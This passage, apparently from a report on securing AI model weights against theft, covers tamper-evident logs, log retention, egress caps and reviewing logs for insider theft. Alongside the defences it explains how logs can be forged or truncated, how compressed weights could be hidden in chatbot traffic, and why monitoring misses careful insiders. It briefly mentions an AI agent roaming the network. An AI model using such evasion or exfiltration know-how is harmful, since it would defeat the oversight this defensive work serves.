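| 4 | 23:30, eval-svc read march-final | 05bc | d16e |

If she changes only the record, it no longer matches its hash, b90a. She can recalculate that hash, but H₃ depends on H₂, and H₄ depends on H₃, so she has to recalculate those too. The chain is then consistent again, but it ends in d16e instead of 05bc.

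Nobody will notice the change unless someone else saved the original hash, 05bc. A hash chain stored entirely on the administrator's own machine therefore gives almost no protection against her. If she instead deletes records 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain, and only the saved hash shows that the chain used to be longer.

The saved hash is only 32 bytes and reveals practically nothing about the records, so a lab could give one to an outside auditor every hour without disclosing anyone's work.

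AWS CloudTrail lets customers check whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file since CloudTrail delivered it (AWS, *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*). Every hour, CloudTrail produces a digest file with the name and hash of each log file from that hour. Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, which links the digests in a chain (AWS, *CloudTrail digest file structure*). AWS signs the digests with its own private key, so the lab's administrator can't forge them.

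To check the logs, someone at the lab runs a command that starts with the latest digest and works backwards. If a digest is missing or invalid, the command lists the period it can't validate, according to AWS. The feature is on by default for new trails (the settings that tell CloudTrail to save its records in a bucket), as AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* explains, but the lab still has to run the check.

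*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on audit trails for AI agents, points out that this system relies on trusting AWS, which doesn't work if AWS is a party to the dispute. That would be a problem if the lab suspected an AWS engineer, but it isn't much of one when the suspect works for the lab.

### Merkle trees

Checking a single record in a hash chain requires a lot of data. To confirm that the record belongs to a chain that ends in a known hash, an auditor needs data from every later record. The example lab creates 25 million records a day, so a record picked at random from a day's chain has about 12.5 million after it on average. Even if the lab chains 32-byte hashes of the records instead of the records themselves, the auditor needs about 400 MB.

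A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. For four records:

- L₁ = hash(0 ‖ R₁), and likewise for L₂, L₃ and L₄
- A = hash(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂)
- B = hash(1 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)
- Root = hash(1 ‖ A ‖ B)

The 0 and 1 keep the hashes of records distinct from the hashes of pairs, so nobody can pass one off as the other.

Suppose an auditor saved the root on Saturday night and now wants to check record 2. The lab sends the record, L₁ and B. The auditor calculates L₂ from the record, then A from L₁ and L₂, then the root from A and B. If the administrator has replaced k.berg with another name, L₂ will be different, and so will A and the root. The auditor can detect the change because the calculated root no longer matches the saved one.

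The auditor needed two extra hashes for a log of four records. Each time the log doubles in size, a proof needs one more. For 25 million records, log₂(25,000,000) is about 24.6, so the tree has 25 levels and a proof needs 25 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 800 bytes. For a year of the lab's records, about 9.1 billion, a proof needs 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes.

Small proofs also help protect privacy, because the lab can show a court or an outside investigator one researcher's record, and prove that it was in the log on Saturday night, without handing over everyone else's.

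*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log built on this principle for cases where auditors don't trust the person who runs it. The system can prove that a record is present, and that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. Without the second proof, a dishonest operator could show each auditor a different version of the log. Auditors also have to compare the roots they receive, because each version looks fine by itself.

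They tested the design on four million log entries from 13 of their department's servers, replayed 20 times to make 80 million. These were the main results:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed on one processor core | 1,750 records per second |
| Speed if other hardware calculates the signatures | 10,500 records per second |
| Size of a proof for one record | About 3 KB |
| Size of the same proof with a hash chain | About 800 MB |
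| Extra storage for the tree | 13.6 GB, on top of 14.0 GB of records |

The example lab's 25 million records a day average 289 per second, which a single core from 2009 could handle. But records come in bursts, and a load like Moreno's creates 250,000 in 100 seconds, or 2,500 per second, which would put that core about 43 seconds behind. Signing took up 83% of the processor time in the test, mostly because the system signed after every record. A lab could sign once a second instead and lose very little protection.

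The prototype produced 8,600 proofs per second for recent records still in memory, but only 32 per second for records scattered over the whole log, because it had to wait for the disk. That's still fast enough for an investigator checking a few hundred reads.

Merkle trees are now used at large scale on the web. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that they have reached the real website, and Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that anyone can check for wrongly issued certificates. It uses Merkle trees in the way that Crosby and Wallach describe, according to Nordberg's *Auditable logs?* (2014). One log at Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, had over 700 million entries by March 2024 (Let's Encrypt, *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability*, 2024). The example lab would create that many read records in 28 days.

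Outsiders constantly check those public logs, but a lab's read log is private, so the lab has to arrange for someone to check it. As Crosby and Wallach write, "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected."

### When someone takes over the machine that writes the log

Records are most vulnerable before they leave the machine that creates them. If an intruder gains administrator rights on gpu-101 at 22:41, the records of how he did it may still be there. Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for this situation:

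1. The machine and a trusted log server start with the same secret key, A₁.
2. When the machine writes record i, it uses the current key, Aᵢ, to calculate a tag from the latest hash in the chain. Nobody can calculate the right tag without the key.
3. The machine calculates the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = hash("Increment Hash" ‖ Aᵢ), and erases the old one.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who finds key 501 can't work out key 500. He can write anything from record 501 onwards, but if he alters an earlier record, its tag will be wrong. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier records forward security. The log server still has A₁, so it can calculate every key and check every tag.

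The machine also encrypts each record with a key it derives from Aᵢ, so the intruder can't read the earlier records either. Machines can write each other's latest hashes into their own logs, so the intruder would have to rewrite several logs to change one unnoticed.

This works against someone who takes over the machine partway through. It's much less useful against an administrator who has controlled it from the beginning, since she can copy A₁ before the machine erases it and forge the entire log. The lab has to rely on separation of duties to protect the log from its own administrators.

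Schneier and Kelsey also acknowledge that the problem goes away if the machine has a fast, reliable connection to the log server, because it can send each record immediately. Machines in an AI cluster have such connections, but a skilled intruder can be faster than the logging software. Linux and similar systems queue new records before saving or sending them, and researchers have shown that an attacker can gain administrator rights and alter the queue before the records leave it.

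*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that deals with this by calculating the tags inside the kernel as events happen. It uses eBPF, so a lab wouldn't have to modify the kernel itself. Nitro also fixes a weakness in an earlier system that stored its tags unencrypted next to the records. An attacker could delete that system's most recent records and restore an older tag, and the shortened log would pass the check.

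The more worrying finding is that, under heavy load, the other logging systems tested lost between 31% and 98% of records because they couldn't keep up, while Nitro lost almost none. A log can therefore pass every cryptographic check with most of its records missing. One of the older systems also used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the programs it was monitoring. These were stress tests on a single machine, so a lab should measure losses on its own cluster. It should also set an alarm on Linux's count of dropped audit records, since a thief could overload a machine on purpose.

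### Missing and false records

Hash chains, Merkle trees and forward security can reveal changes made to a record after it was logged, but not reads that the system never recorded. If someone turns off the changelog for one machine before copying a checkpoint, there is no record to alter, and a later check of the hash chain will find nothing wrong.

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever is written to it, including false entries. If a thief uses a colleague's password, the log will record the colleague's name, with a valid proof that nobody has changed the entry. That proof might lead a jury to trust the entry more than it should. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program can insert garbage into the log in their own system.

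Comparing the storage log with the decryption log and the network flow records can help reveal missing or false records, so the lab should hash and lock each of the three separately, under different administrators if possible. A thief would then have to falsify all three consistently before the records leave the machines that produced them.

### How long a lab needs the records

Linwei Ding's case is a useful test of a retention period because Google took 19 months to discover his first upload. Google searched its records on 29 December 2023. If it had kept them for only 12 months, it would have lost the records of the first seven months of uploads, and if it had kept them for 90 days, it would have lost the records of the whole series. Investigators also want records from before a theft, because the thief may have looked through other checkpoints first or tested how much he could copy without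 being questioned.

For nearly five years, OMB's *M-21-31*, a 2021 memorandum from the White House budget office, required US federal agencies to keep logs for 30 months, the first 12 in searchable form and the next 18 in an archive, as Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* recounts. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) traces the rule to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers spent months inside government networks before anyone noticed.

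OMB rescinded that rule on 22 May 2026 and replaced it with a memorandum from its director, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). Vought argues that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies now have to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Staff may have to do some work before they can use retrievable logs, such as moving them out of an archive.

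The new memorandum is inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its list of minimum requirements gives six months, but its table of maturity levels requires only three months at "Advanced", the highest level with a deadline. The table lists six months only at the level above that.

Some industries have their own rules. Tech Jacks Solutions' *IT log and record retention requirements* gives these minimums:

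| Rule | Who it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| M-21-31 (2021, rescinded) | US federal agencies | 30 months |
| M-26-14 (2026) | US federal agencies | 12 months |
| PCI DSS | Companies that handle payment cards | 12 months |
| HIPAA | US healthcare organisations | 6 years |

HIPAA's six-year retention period applies to security documentation, and the rule doesn't specifically mention raw access logs. None of these rules was written for model weights, so a lab can't simply adopt one. The most common period in the table, twelve months, would have been too short in the Ding case.

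The old federal rule failed because agencies had to keep logs from nearly everything. Reads of weights are a much narrower category. At 37.5 GB a day, the example lab's bucket logs would take up about 34 TB over 30 months, less than the size of three of its 14 TB training checkpoints. Compression would reduce that to between 3.4 and 6.8 TB. Storing the compressed logs would cost at most about $157 a month at AWS's price for long-term log storage. The cluster's Lustre records, at 25 MB a day, would add only 23 GB before compression.

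So for weight reads, cost is hardly an argument against 30 months. There are better ones.

### Reasons not to keep everything

A manager could use 30 months of read logs for purposes unrelated to theft, such as comparing how late people worked or how many experiments they ran. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so a lab with staff in Europe would have to choose one and justify it. The slow discovery in the Ding case is a good argument for keeping logs for about two years, but not for keeping them forever.

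Vought ordered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, to provide guidance on how to keep logs from unlawfully capturing or exposing data.

The other risk is that someone steals the log. A thief who reads it can learn which checkpoints exist, where the lab stores them, which service accounts open them and at what times a 2 TB read looks normal. The file names may also reveal unreleased models. In their guide, the cyber agencies call the systems that collect and search an organisation's logs "attractive targets for malicious actors", partly because they contain so much information. If the lab copied the whole log to an easily searchable system and kept it there for 30 months, an intruder would get all of this information at once.

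Privacy and write-once storage also conflict. If the lab locks its records for 30 months and then finds that it logged something it shouldn't have, it can't delete the entry. One solution is to encrypt each month's records with a different key and keep the keys outside the write-once storage. If the lab destroys a key, nobody can read that month's records, but they remain in storage and their hashes still match. The keys then need as much protection as the log, because a thief could destroy a key to make the evidence of the theft unreadable.

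When the lock expires, the lab needs a way to delete old records without letting anyone delete recent ones. Crosby and Wallach call their solution "safe deletion". The operator removes records that meet a rule the auditors agreed to, such as being over 30 months old, and leaves enough hashes in the tree to prove that each missing record met the rule. In one test, they deleted 98% of a four-million-record log, keeping only the records from one server. Building the smaller tree took 14 seconds.

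### Dividing the log into tiers

A lab can store different records in different ways. CISA's *Logging Reference Architecture*, which accompanies the new federal rule, distinguishes between searchable, retrievable and immutable data. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA considers choosing between them one of the most important storage decisions, because searchable storage is expensive and most records don't need to stay in it. Barmettler's *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (2026) dates the document to 20 August 2026, so agencies are still implementing it.

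For the example lab, the tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Contents | How long | Size before compression | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable | All records of weight reads | First 6 months | 6.8 TB | Reviewers |
| Archive | The same records, encrypted | Until 30 months | 27 TB | Investigators, with two people's approval |
| Locked evidence | Saved root hashes, one joined record per model load, and records for open investigations | As long as the weights are worth stealing, or until a case closes | Under 1 GB, plus any case records | Investigators, with two people's approval |

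Joined records, like the one that combined 1,003 log entries for Moreno's job into eight fields, take up about 2 KB each. At 100 a day, that is 73 MB a year, so the lab could easily keep them for a decade. They would show who loaded the March model and when, which an investigator needs to know first.

The original log entries should be kept along with the summaries. CISA warns that summaries can prove inadequate once an analyst starts to investigate, according to Help Net Security. If a bug in the joining software attributed some of Moreno's reads to the wrong job, nobody could find the error without the original entries. CISA also advises against keeping the only lasting copy of a record in the search system, which may alter or shorten records when it imports them.

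To protect employees' privacy, the lab could use a code instead of a name in every record and keep the list that matches codes to names in a separate system. The source identity that AWS attaches to each action can contain such a code. The lab should do this from the start, because replacing names later would change the records, and they would no longer match their hashes. Reviewers could still notice that researcher 4471 had copied three checkpoints in a week, but they would need approval to learn the researcher's name.

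RAND notes that once a company has published a model, there's no longer any point in securing particular copies of it. The lab could then delete that model's read records on the normal schedule and stop keeping the joined records, unless it was investigating someone who had also read unreleased models.

Separation of duties needs to cover deletion as well as the rest of the log. At the highest level of the new federal rule, Vought requires two separate approvals before an agency retires old logs. The lab also needs a way to stop scheduled deletion immediately when it suspects a theft. If the lab learned that someone had taken a checkpoint 29 months earlier, it would have about a month to copy the records before the system deleted them.

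## How much data leaving should count as a possible theft?

For the example lab's 2 TB model, staff should check any unapproved transfer of more than about 1 GB out of the environment that holds the weights. The total that leaves over the model's useful life should probably stay below 20 GB. Both figures are far below 2 TB because a thief doesn't need an exact copy. They suit places where researchers work directly with the weights, but not a large public chatbot, which can send out 20 GB of text in under an hour, or the inside of a cluster, where jobs read terabytes all day.

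### Why size helps the defender

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* lists two advantages for the defender: weights are large, and a model's output, which is mostly text, is predictable. If Ana Moreno's maths evaluation has 10,000 problems and the model writes 1,000 words on each, the answers total about 60 MB. The weights are more than 30,000 times larger.

A cap on outgoing data also works against attacks that the lab hasn't thought of. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they got in. This is true only if the lab counts data leaving by every route, including disks carried out of the building, which a network limit doesn't cover.

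The attacker's main advantage is that a popular model answers a huge number of requests. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues assume that an average user receives 10 pages of text a day, which is about 6,700 tokens, or 14 KB in a simple encoding. With 100 million users, the answers add up to 1.4 TB a day, so in a day and a half the service sends out as much data as the model contains. An attacker who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the model in that traffic without changing the total much.

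Compression helps the defender because text generally compresses much better than weights. The best lossless method that Rinberg and colleagues tested reduced chat text to about 9% of its size in a simple encoding, which would bring the 1.4 TB down to about 125 GB. The lab could then set a lower cap without cutting users off.

They also suggest a much stricter arrangement for the most capable models. The large model answers only yes-or-no questions, and a small model outside the protected environment writes the text that users read. In their tests, the small model asked the large one ten questions about each problem that only the large model had solved. The small model then solved 23% to 72% of these problems on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of the gain came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school maths problems, it solved 19% by answering its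 own questions, compared with 23% when the large model answered them. Users would therefore lose most of the benefit of the better model on many tasks.

### How long a copy takes to leave

The transfer time is the size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The example lab's 2 TB of weights is 16 trillion bits. If the thief first reduces each parameter from 16 bits to 4, the copy shrinks to 500 GB, or 4 trillion bits.

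| Connection speed | Full copy (2 TB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds |

Real transfers are somewhat slower because other traffic shares the connection, but an alert alone is still of little use at the higher speeds. If a log record takes five minutes to arrive, a 4-bit copy on a 10-gigabit connection is nearly complete before anyone can read the record. The lab needs either a slower connection or software that blocks the transfer automatically.

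Slowing a theft also gives the lab more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the lab has the same probability p of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, a full copy sent at 1 megabit per second has about a 16% chance of getting out unnoticed. A 4-bit copy has a 63% chance because it takes a quarter of the time. Assuming a constant p is optimistic when the thief is a careful insider, who may know what the monitoring looks for.

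### RAND's caps

RAND suggests a closed environment for researchers at SL3, with total output kept below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. The allowance depends on which figure the lab uses for that size.

RAND advises assuming that stolen weights are stored at 4 bits each, because models still perform decently in that form. It also suggests that even 25% of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities, since many models are mixtures of experts, in which only some sections work on each token. It therefore recommends treating the weights as at most a tenth of their actual size, and preferably less.

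| What the lab assumes a thief needs | Size | 1% per year |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 2 TB | 20 GB |
| 4-bit copy | 500 GB | 5 GB |
| One tenth of the full size | 200 GB | 2 GB |
| A quarter of a 4-bit copy | 125 GB | 1.25 GB |

A thief who takes a quarter of the model at 4 bits moves only a sixteenth of the full size, as the last row shows, so the tenfold discount doesn't cover this case. Brown and colleagues, who tested small models, estimate that attackers could make stolen weights 16 to 100 times smaller. At 100 times smaller, the example lab's 2 TB becomes 20 GB, which equals a full year's allowance if that allowance is set at 1% of the original size.

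At SL4 the cap is higher, at 5% per year, but it applies to every continuous connection out of the protected setup, including answers to customers, whereas the SL3 cap applies only to some ways of using the weights. Hardware has to enforce the SL4 cap, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. An administrator would have to replace a cable to raise its limit, whereas she could change a software setting from her desk.

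For the example lab, 5% per year is 100 GB, or about 25 kilobits per second. At 14 KB per person per day, that would serve about 20,000 average users, or 220,000 with the best compression from Rinberg's tests. A protected setup can be a single machine or a whole data centre, so a company with millions of users would need many small setups. But each setup has its own allowance, so five could together let out 500 GB a year, enough for a complete 4-bit copy. RAND acknowledges that setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

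SL5 also limits the data leaving a completely isolated network to 50 GB a month. That adds up to 600 GB a year, which is again more than a 4-bit copy of the weights. This cap is a backstop for other controls. Transfers out should be rare, several people have to review and approve each one, and each storage device can hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

### Totals and individual quotas

RAND's illustrative figures for SL3 are inconsistent. In one example, a server returns at most 400 KB per hour, or about 3.5 GB a year, which is less than 1% of a 4-bit copy of the example lab's model (500 GB). RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have 1 GB of output per month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, about 170 times the server's limit, and could remove a full copy's worth of data in ten months.

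A third figure is off by a smaller factor. RAND writes that researchers could read no more than about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB per hour is about 890 bits per second.

These are only examples. At 1 GB a month, one person would need about 42 years to take out 500 GB, and 50 researchers are unlikely to conspire. But an intruder might steal many of their accounts, and the limit wouldn't stop someone who controlled all 50. Whoever administers the quotas might also be able to raise them.

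The same problem affects public accounts. RAND suggests limiting how fast each account can get answers, and estimates that even at 100 tokens per second a thief would probably need months to extract all the weights. A token carries at most about 17 bits, so at that rate a single account would need about 76 years to extract 500 GB, while 1,000 accounts would need four weeks. Fake customer accounts are much easier to obtain than researchers' accounts.

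The lab needs a cap on the total data leaving as well as individual quotas, and it should set the total first. One way is to divide the size of the smallest copy that might be useful to a thief by how long the model will be worth stealing. If those are 20 GB and two years, the total should stay below 10 GB a year. Split among 50 researchers, that's 200 MB each per year, or about 17 MB a month.

This quota is enough for test scores and short reports, but too small for many researchers who study a model's inner workings, since they may need large recordings of its internal activity. RAND's alternative for them is an isolated network, where they can run anything on the weights but can't take electronic devices in or out. That's expensive and hard to provide for many people. If a lab gives these researchers a larger quota instead, the cap no longer rules out a theft, so the lab should monitor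 them more closely.

The lab also has to add up transfers over long periods. If it sends an alert only when someone transfers more than 1 GB in a day, an insider can take 0.9 GB a day and have 20 GB in just over three weeks. A running total for each person and for the whole environment would catch this, as long as it doesn't reset every month.

### Inside the cluster and at its boundary

Volume is a poor sign of theft inside a cluster. If the example lab's training run restarts five times a day from its 14 TB checkpoint and other jobs load the 2 TB model 100 times, they read 270 TB a day, and one stolen copy of the model adds less than 1%.

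The same copy is obvious when it crosses the research environment's boundary. If the environment sends out 10 GB a year, it averages about 27 MB a day. A 2 TB copy is more than 70,000 times that daily average, and even a 20 GB copy is over 700 times. Volume limits would still miss small research artifacts.

A theft is easier to notice if the lab draws the boundary around both the cluster and the bucket for checkpoints, and measures what leaves the two together. If the bucket is outside, the lab sends 14 TB across the boundary every time it saves a checkpoint, and a thief's 2 TB is hard to notice. Under SL4, the boundary may surround a whole data centre, and traffic to the AI company's own offices then counts as leaving.

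Some full copies of the weights have to leave, for example when the lab sets up inference servers in a new data centre. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy, and requires the organisation to monitor and record it. The lab can exempt these copies from the cap on outgoing data and check that each one's destination and size match its approval. It should block a 2 TB transfer that has no approval by default, even if an engineer just forgot the paperwork.

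After an alert at the boundary, the read log and the scheduler's log can show whose job had opened the weights on the sending machine.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls the company uses to restrict the flow of data out of the secure computing environments where it stores its model weights. If the company detects a possible theft through unusual bandwidth use, its security systems can block the traffic. Outsiders can't tell how strict the limits are.

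In May 2025, Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed, which implies that they weren't that low yet.

To limit outgoing data, Anthropic first had to understand and control how data was leaving its internal systems, and it reported that this work had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Other labs would probably benefit from doing the same. A lab needs to know what normally leaves its cluster before it can choose a sensible threshold, and measuring the traffic for a few months may reveal transfers that nobody can explain.

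Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed egress controls first among its notable protections for weights and no longer called them "preliminary". It described them as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Neither this description nor the 2025 one gives a rate, so readers can't compare them with RAND's percentages. A loose limit would also help a thief with a much smaller copy more than the phrase "multi-terabyte" suggests.

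The February report also excludes sophisticated insiders from the scope of these protections. Anthropic defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. They include many of the people whose reads a lab would most want to review. A bandwidth limit still slows them down if they can't change or bypass it, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections as a whole would stop them.

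Anthropic's August 2026 report still lists egress limits among its ten controls, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version of the report withholds caveats on six of the controls and doesn't identify which six, so the egress limits may have exceptions that outsiders don't know about.

Anthropic has also considered moving weights to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connections. In an undated progress update, it reports that it has built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and that it plans to run inference in isolated environments soon. It has also built a prototype that checks whether answers really came from a particular set of weights. A check like this could help with the public chatbot, where a thief's data might be only a tiny share of the traffic, and a volume limit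 high enough to allow normal use would be too high to stop the theft on its own.

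## How are the logs reviewed, and how well does review catch insiders?

A lab can review its read logs with fixed rules, by comparing people with their colleagues, by investigating anything unfamiliar, or by checking a random sample. These methods can find reads that don't fit the reader's job, but they often miss a thief whose job includes reading the weights. In an unusually realistic test, Google's monitoring system found only three or four of 15 volunteers posing as insiders, even though Google had told the volunteers to look outside their own area of work.

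A read session combines everything one person or job reads from one checkpoint into a single record, like Moreno's. Suppose the example lab has 50,000 sessions a day, of which only about 100 load the full current model. The rest read older checkpoints, fine-tuned versions or single files.

### Four review methods

A fixed rule describes something that should never happen, such as a read with no matching job or approval. That rule would flag the engineer who copied the March checkpoint on a Saturday night, because she hadn't submitted a job. Rules are easy to run, and reviewers can easily tell why an alert went off, but someone has to think of each rule in advance. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's system, argues that rules work very well against known attacks, but that companies and attackers change too fast for rules to cover everything.

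Comparison software looks for reads that are unusual for a particular person. It can compare them with the person's own past, which helps if a thief signs in as Moreno and reads from an unfamiliar machine at 3 am. It also raises false alarms when someone changes teams. Facade mainly compares people with their colleagues instead:

1. It describes each file by who has opened it before.
2. It describes each person by who they work with, based on meetings, code reviews, managers and business area.
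3. It gives a read a high score if people like this one rarely open files like that one.

Google had too few real thefts to learn from, so it made artificial ones. It took real accesses and swapped the people, for example by pairing Alice's file with Bob's colleagues, and trained the software to tell real pairs from swapped ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this ranks accesses by a quantity called lift, with the lowest lift the most suspicious:

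lift = P(file | kind of person) / P(file)

Suppose the March model accounts for 2% of all reads at the example lab, but 20% of reads by people with colleagues like Moreno's. Her lift is 10, so her read looks normal. If the model accounts for only 0.01% of reads by billing engineers, their lift is 0.005, and the same read by one of them looks very strange. Reading a rarely used file isn't suspicious in itself. If only three people ever open an old checkpoint and they all work together, their lift is high.

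Facade ignores the first access to any new file, because the file has no history yet. A large training run can save over a hundred checkpoints a day, so a lab that copies this design should treat all checkpoints from one run as a single file.

RAND's SL4 benchmark is stricter. Instead of describing bad behaviour, the lab lists the few kinds of behaviour it understands and investigates everything else. The example lab's list might include:

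- training runs that restart from their own latest checkpoint
- approved evaluation programs on the evaluation cluster
- the nightly backup
- copies to inference servers that several people have approved

After investigating an unfamiliar read, staff either add it to the list or treat it as a breach. RAND describes this process for data moving in and out of the protected environment and suggests that labs could extend it to other logs, though perhaps not to everything. Researchers constantly try new things, so there would be many alerts in the first few months. Each addition to the list also gives a thief another pattern to imitate.

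The remaining method is to check some sessions by hand, which RAND recommends at SL3 and above. If reviewers at the example lab check 50 random sessions a day, any given session has a 0.1% chance of being checked, so a thief who needs only one session will almost certainly be missed. But random checks don't depend on anyone's idea of what a theft looks like, so they can reveal improper reads that the other methods miss.

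The table compares the methods on three invented thefts.

| Method | Engineer copies the model without a job | Billing engineer submits a job that loads the model | Moreno adds a line to a real evaluation that sends the weights out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Not if the job has an approval | No |
| Comparison with colleagues | Probably not, since her team often reads it | Yes | No |
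| List of known behaviours | Yes | Yes | Only if the list covers outgoing traffic |
| 50 random checks a day | 0.1% chance | 0.1% chance | Under 0.1%, since the reviewer also has to notice the line |

All four happen after the read has started, and a 2 TB copy can take less than half an hour. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore also requires security staff to review sensitive actions before they go ahead. Prior review would be far too slow for 50,000 sessions a day, but it's reasonable for the few in which a person wants direct access to a full copy.

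### Decoy weights

Decoy weights are fake weight files that nobody has a reason to open, so any read of them is suspicious. RAND suggests putting a fake copy on a badly secured server that no employee has access to, and not telling most employees about it. If the lab exempts programs that open every file, such as backups and virus scanners, there should be very few false alarms.

RAND includes decoys, generally called honeypots, at SL3 and asks for better ones at SL4, but it notes that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective. It doesn't give their reasons, but one likely reason is that an insider often knows exactly what to take. Moreno tested the March model herself, so she wouldn't bother with a promising-looking file on a server she had never used.

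Decoys are more likely to catch people who have to search, such as an outsider with a stolen password or a curious employee from another team. They could also catch an AI agent that explores parts of the network it doesn't need. A few decoys are probably worth having because they're cheap and reviewers can take every alert seriously. But the fact that no one has opened a decoy is very weak evidence that someone like Moreno hasn't taken the real weights.

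### One theft in 18 million sessions

Thefts are so rare that even an accurate detector's alarms are almost all false. Suppose one session a year at the example lab is malicious, and the lab's software is certain to flag it but also flags 0.1% of normal sessions.

- Sessions per year: 50,000 × 365 = 18,250,000
- False alarms per year: 18,250,000 × 0.001 = 18,250
- True alarms per year: 1
- Chance that any one alarm is real: 1 in 18,251, or about 0.005%

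The lab would get 50 alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 12.5 hours a day, the work of about three full-time reviewers. A frontier lab can staff that, since RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people. The bigger problem is that a reviewer who has dismissed thousands of false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

The problem gets worse as the number of events grows. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that a company with 10 million events a day would get 10,000 alerts a day at the same 0.1% rate, and they expect analysts would quickly start to ignore them.

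### Joining signals

The lab can improve the odds by combining the alarm with other facts about the session. The percentages here are invented:

| Signal | Share of false alarms with it | Share of thefts with it | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 2% | 50% | × 25 |
| New destination for the data | 5% | 80% | × 16 |
| Reader recently resigned | 1% | 30% | × 30 |

Each signal multiplies the odds of theft by how many times more common it is among thefts than among false alarms. An alarm starts with odds of 1 to 18,250. All three signals together multiply those odds by 25 × 16 × 30 = 12,000, which makes them 12,000 to 18,250, or about a 40% chance of theft.

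But a lab that investigates only alarms with all three signals will miss most thefts:

| Alarms the lab investigates | False alarms per year | Share of thefts found | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18,250 | 100% | 0.005% |
| No approval | 365 | 50% | 0.14% |
| No approval and new destination | 18 | 40% | 2.1% |
| All three signals | 0.2 | 12% | 40% |
| Any two of the three | 31 | 55% | 1.8% |

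Investigating alarms with any two signals looks like the best choice. The lab would catch more than half of thefts and get one false alarm about every 12 days. That's rare enough for software to pause the transfer automatically while someone phones the researcher. If there were 50 false alarms a day, researchers would soon demand that the lab turn the pause off.

These calculations assume that the signals are independent, which is too optimistic. An engineer fixing an urgent fault may skip the approval and also send data somewhere new. If half of the false alarms without an approval also had a new destination, the lab would get about 180 false alarms a year with both signals instead of 18.

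Resignations also often come after the theft, as allegedly happened at xAI. So when someone resigns, the lab should recheck that person's sessions from the past few months.

### Tests on simulated employees

Much of the research on detecting insiders uses Carnegie Mellon University's CERT dataset, which contains simulated logs of an invented organisation. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) describes logs of 1,000 employees over 17 months. In one popular version, 70 employees (7% of the staff) carry out 7,323 malicious actions.

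Their detector reached 96.61% accuracy on several versions combined, according to *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026). Accuracy is a poor measure when thefts are rare. At the example lab, software that never raised an alarm would classify more than 99.9999% of sessions correctly.

The data are also easier than real life. The CERT dataset simulates normal behaviour by random sampling. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees are much more varied and unpredictable, and expect false-alarm rates measured on CERT to be too low. Even those rates are often around 1%, which would give the example lab 500 false alarms a day.

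The thefts in CERT follow scripts, and Flynt lists several things the dataset leaves out, including sign-in records from an identity system and signs of someone gathering files on a machine before taking them. Flynt reports that existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but only 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer simulated dataset with 15 types of insider attack. F1 combines the share of thefts a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and its maximum is 1.

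### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read many kinds of records together and explain their conclusions in ordinary language. Recent tests suggest they could save reviewers a lot of work, but also that a high score can be misleading.

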